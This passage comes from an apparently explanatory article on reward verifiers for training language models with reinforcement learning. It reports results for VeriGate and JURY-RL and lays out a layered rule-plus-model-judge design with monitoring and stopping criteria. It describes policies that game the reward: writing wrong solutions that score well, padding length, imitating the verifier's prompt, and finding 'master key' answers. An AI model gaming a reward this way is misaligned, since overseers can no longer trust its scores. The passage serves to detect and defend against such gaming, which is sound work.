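| How training uses the step scores | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Combined into one score per solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Credited step by step (VeriGate) | 21.7 | 27.8 |

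Without the gate, the policy learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, but with it even the crude method beat the rule alone. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that shifting or scaling all of a question's credits equally leaves VeriGate's advantages unchanged. That rules out one way of inflating the reward, but a longer solution still adds more scores to its sums, so padding might inflate it too. On questions that the policy still couldn't solve after a first round of training, the rate of correct answers stayed close to zero under every method, including VeriGate.

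When there is no answer key, a proof checker can replace the rule. In JURY-RL, which Gupta and Joshi review, the policy's most common answer to a question earns the reward only if the system can prove it in Lean. For three models, training this way matched training with real answer keys on the average score across nine benchmarks. One model scored 35.40 with proofs and 35.56 with keys. Requiring a proof keeps the policy from being rewarded for a common mistake, which happens when the majority answer serves as the key. But a model still has to translate the question and answer into Lean, and it can get the translation wrong.

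### A worked design

Gupta and Joshi found no single defence that handles random, systematic and exploitable errors, so it makes sense to use several. Suppose a team wants to train a model on science questions with short reference answers, such as "sodium chloride" or "3.2 kJ". The numbers below are assumptions, except for the rule's recall, which is in the range Huang and colleagues measured for such questions.

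1. The policy must put its final answer in a box. A program extracts it and gives no reward if the box is missing or empty, has no letter or digit, is longer than 200 characters, or imitates the verifier's prompt.
2. A rule removes stray punctuation and compares the answer with the key. It accepts 50% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones.
3. A small model judges the answers that the rule rejects. It sees the question, the key and the extracted answer, and replies with one word. The team has fine-tuned it on ordinary examples and several kinds of hostile ones. It accepts 85% of the correct answers it sees and 3% of the wrong ones.

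If 400 of 1,000 answers are correct, the rule accepts 200 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. The model then accepts another 170 correct answers and about 18 wrong ones. Together they have a true positive rate of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 4%, and 94% of the answers they accept are correct.

Before training, the team should measure these rates on a few hundred labelled answers that its own policy produced and the rule rejected. It should also test the model on at least 300 hostile answers of kinds left out of the fine-tuning. If the model accepts more than a few of them, the team should harden it again or begin training with the rule alone.

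During training, the most useful number to watch is the share of rewards that come from the model. It starts at 188 out of 394, or 48%. If the policy learns a trick that only the model accepts, this share rises and the rule's acceptance rate falls. Real progress should raise the rule's acceptance rate too. Recording both numbers at every step takes no extra work.

Every 50 steps, a stronger judge from another model family should check 200 answers that only the model accepted, and a person should read 20 of them. About 19 of the 200 will be wrong at first. The team should also list the most common accepted answers, because an answer accepted for many unrelated questions is a sign of a master key. Grading a fixed set of test questions with both the rule and the stronger judge shows whether the policy is still improving.

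The team should decide when to stop before seeing any results. It could reasonably pause if more than 40 of the 200 checked answers are wrong, or if the training reward rises over two consecutive checks while the stronger judge's test score falls. It would then return to the last checkpoint that passed, add the new false positives to the model's training data, and repeat the tests before continuing. If this happens again, the team can stop using the model's verdicts and finish with the rule alone, which misses half of the correct answers but gives the policy much less to exploit.
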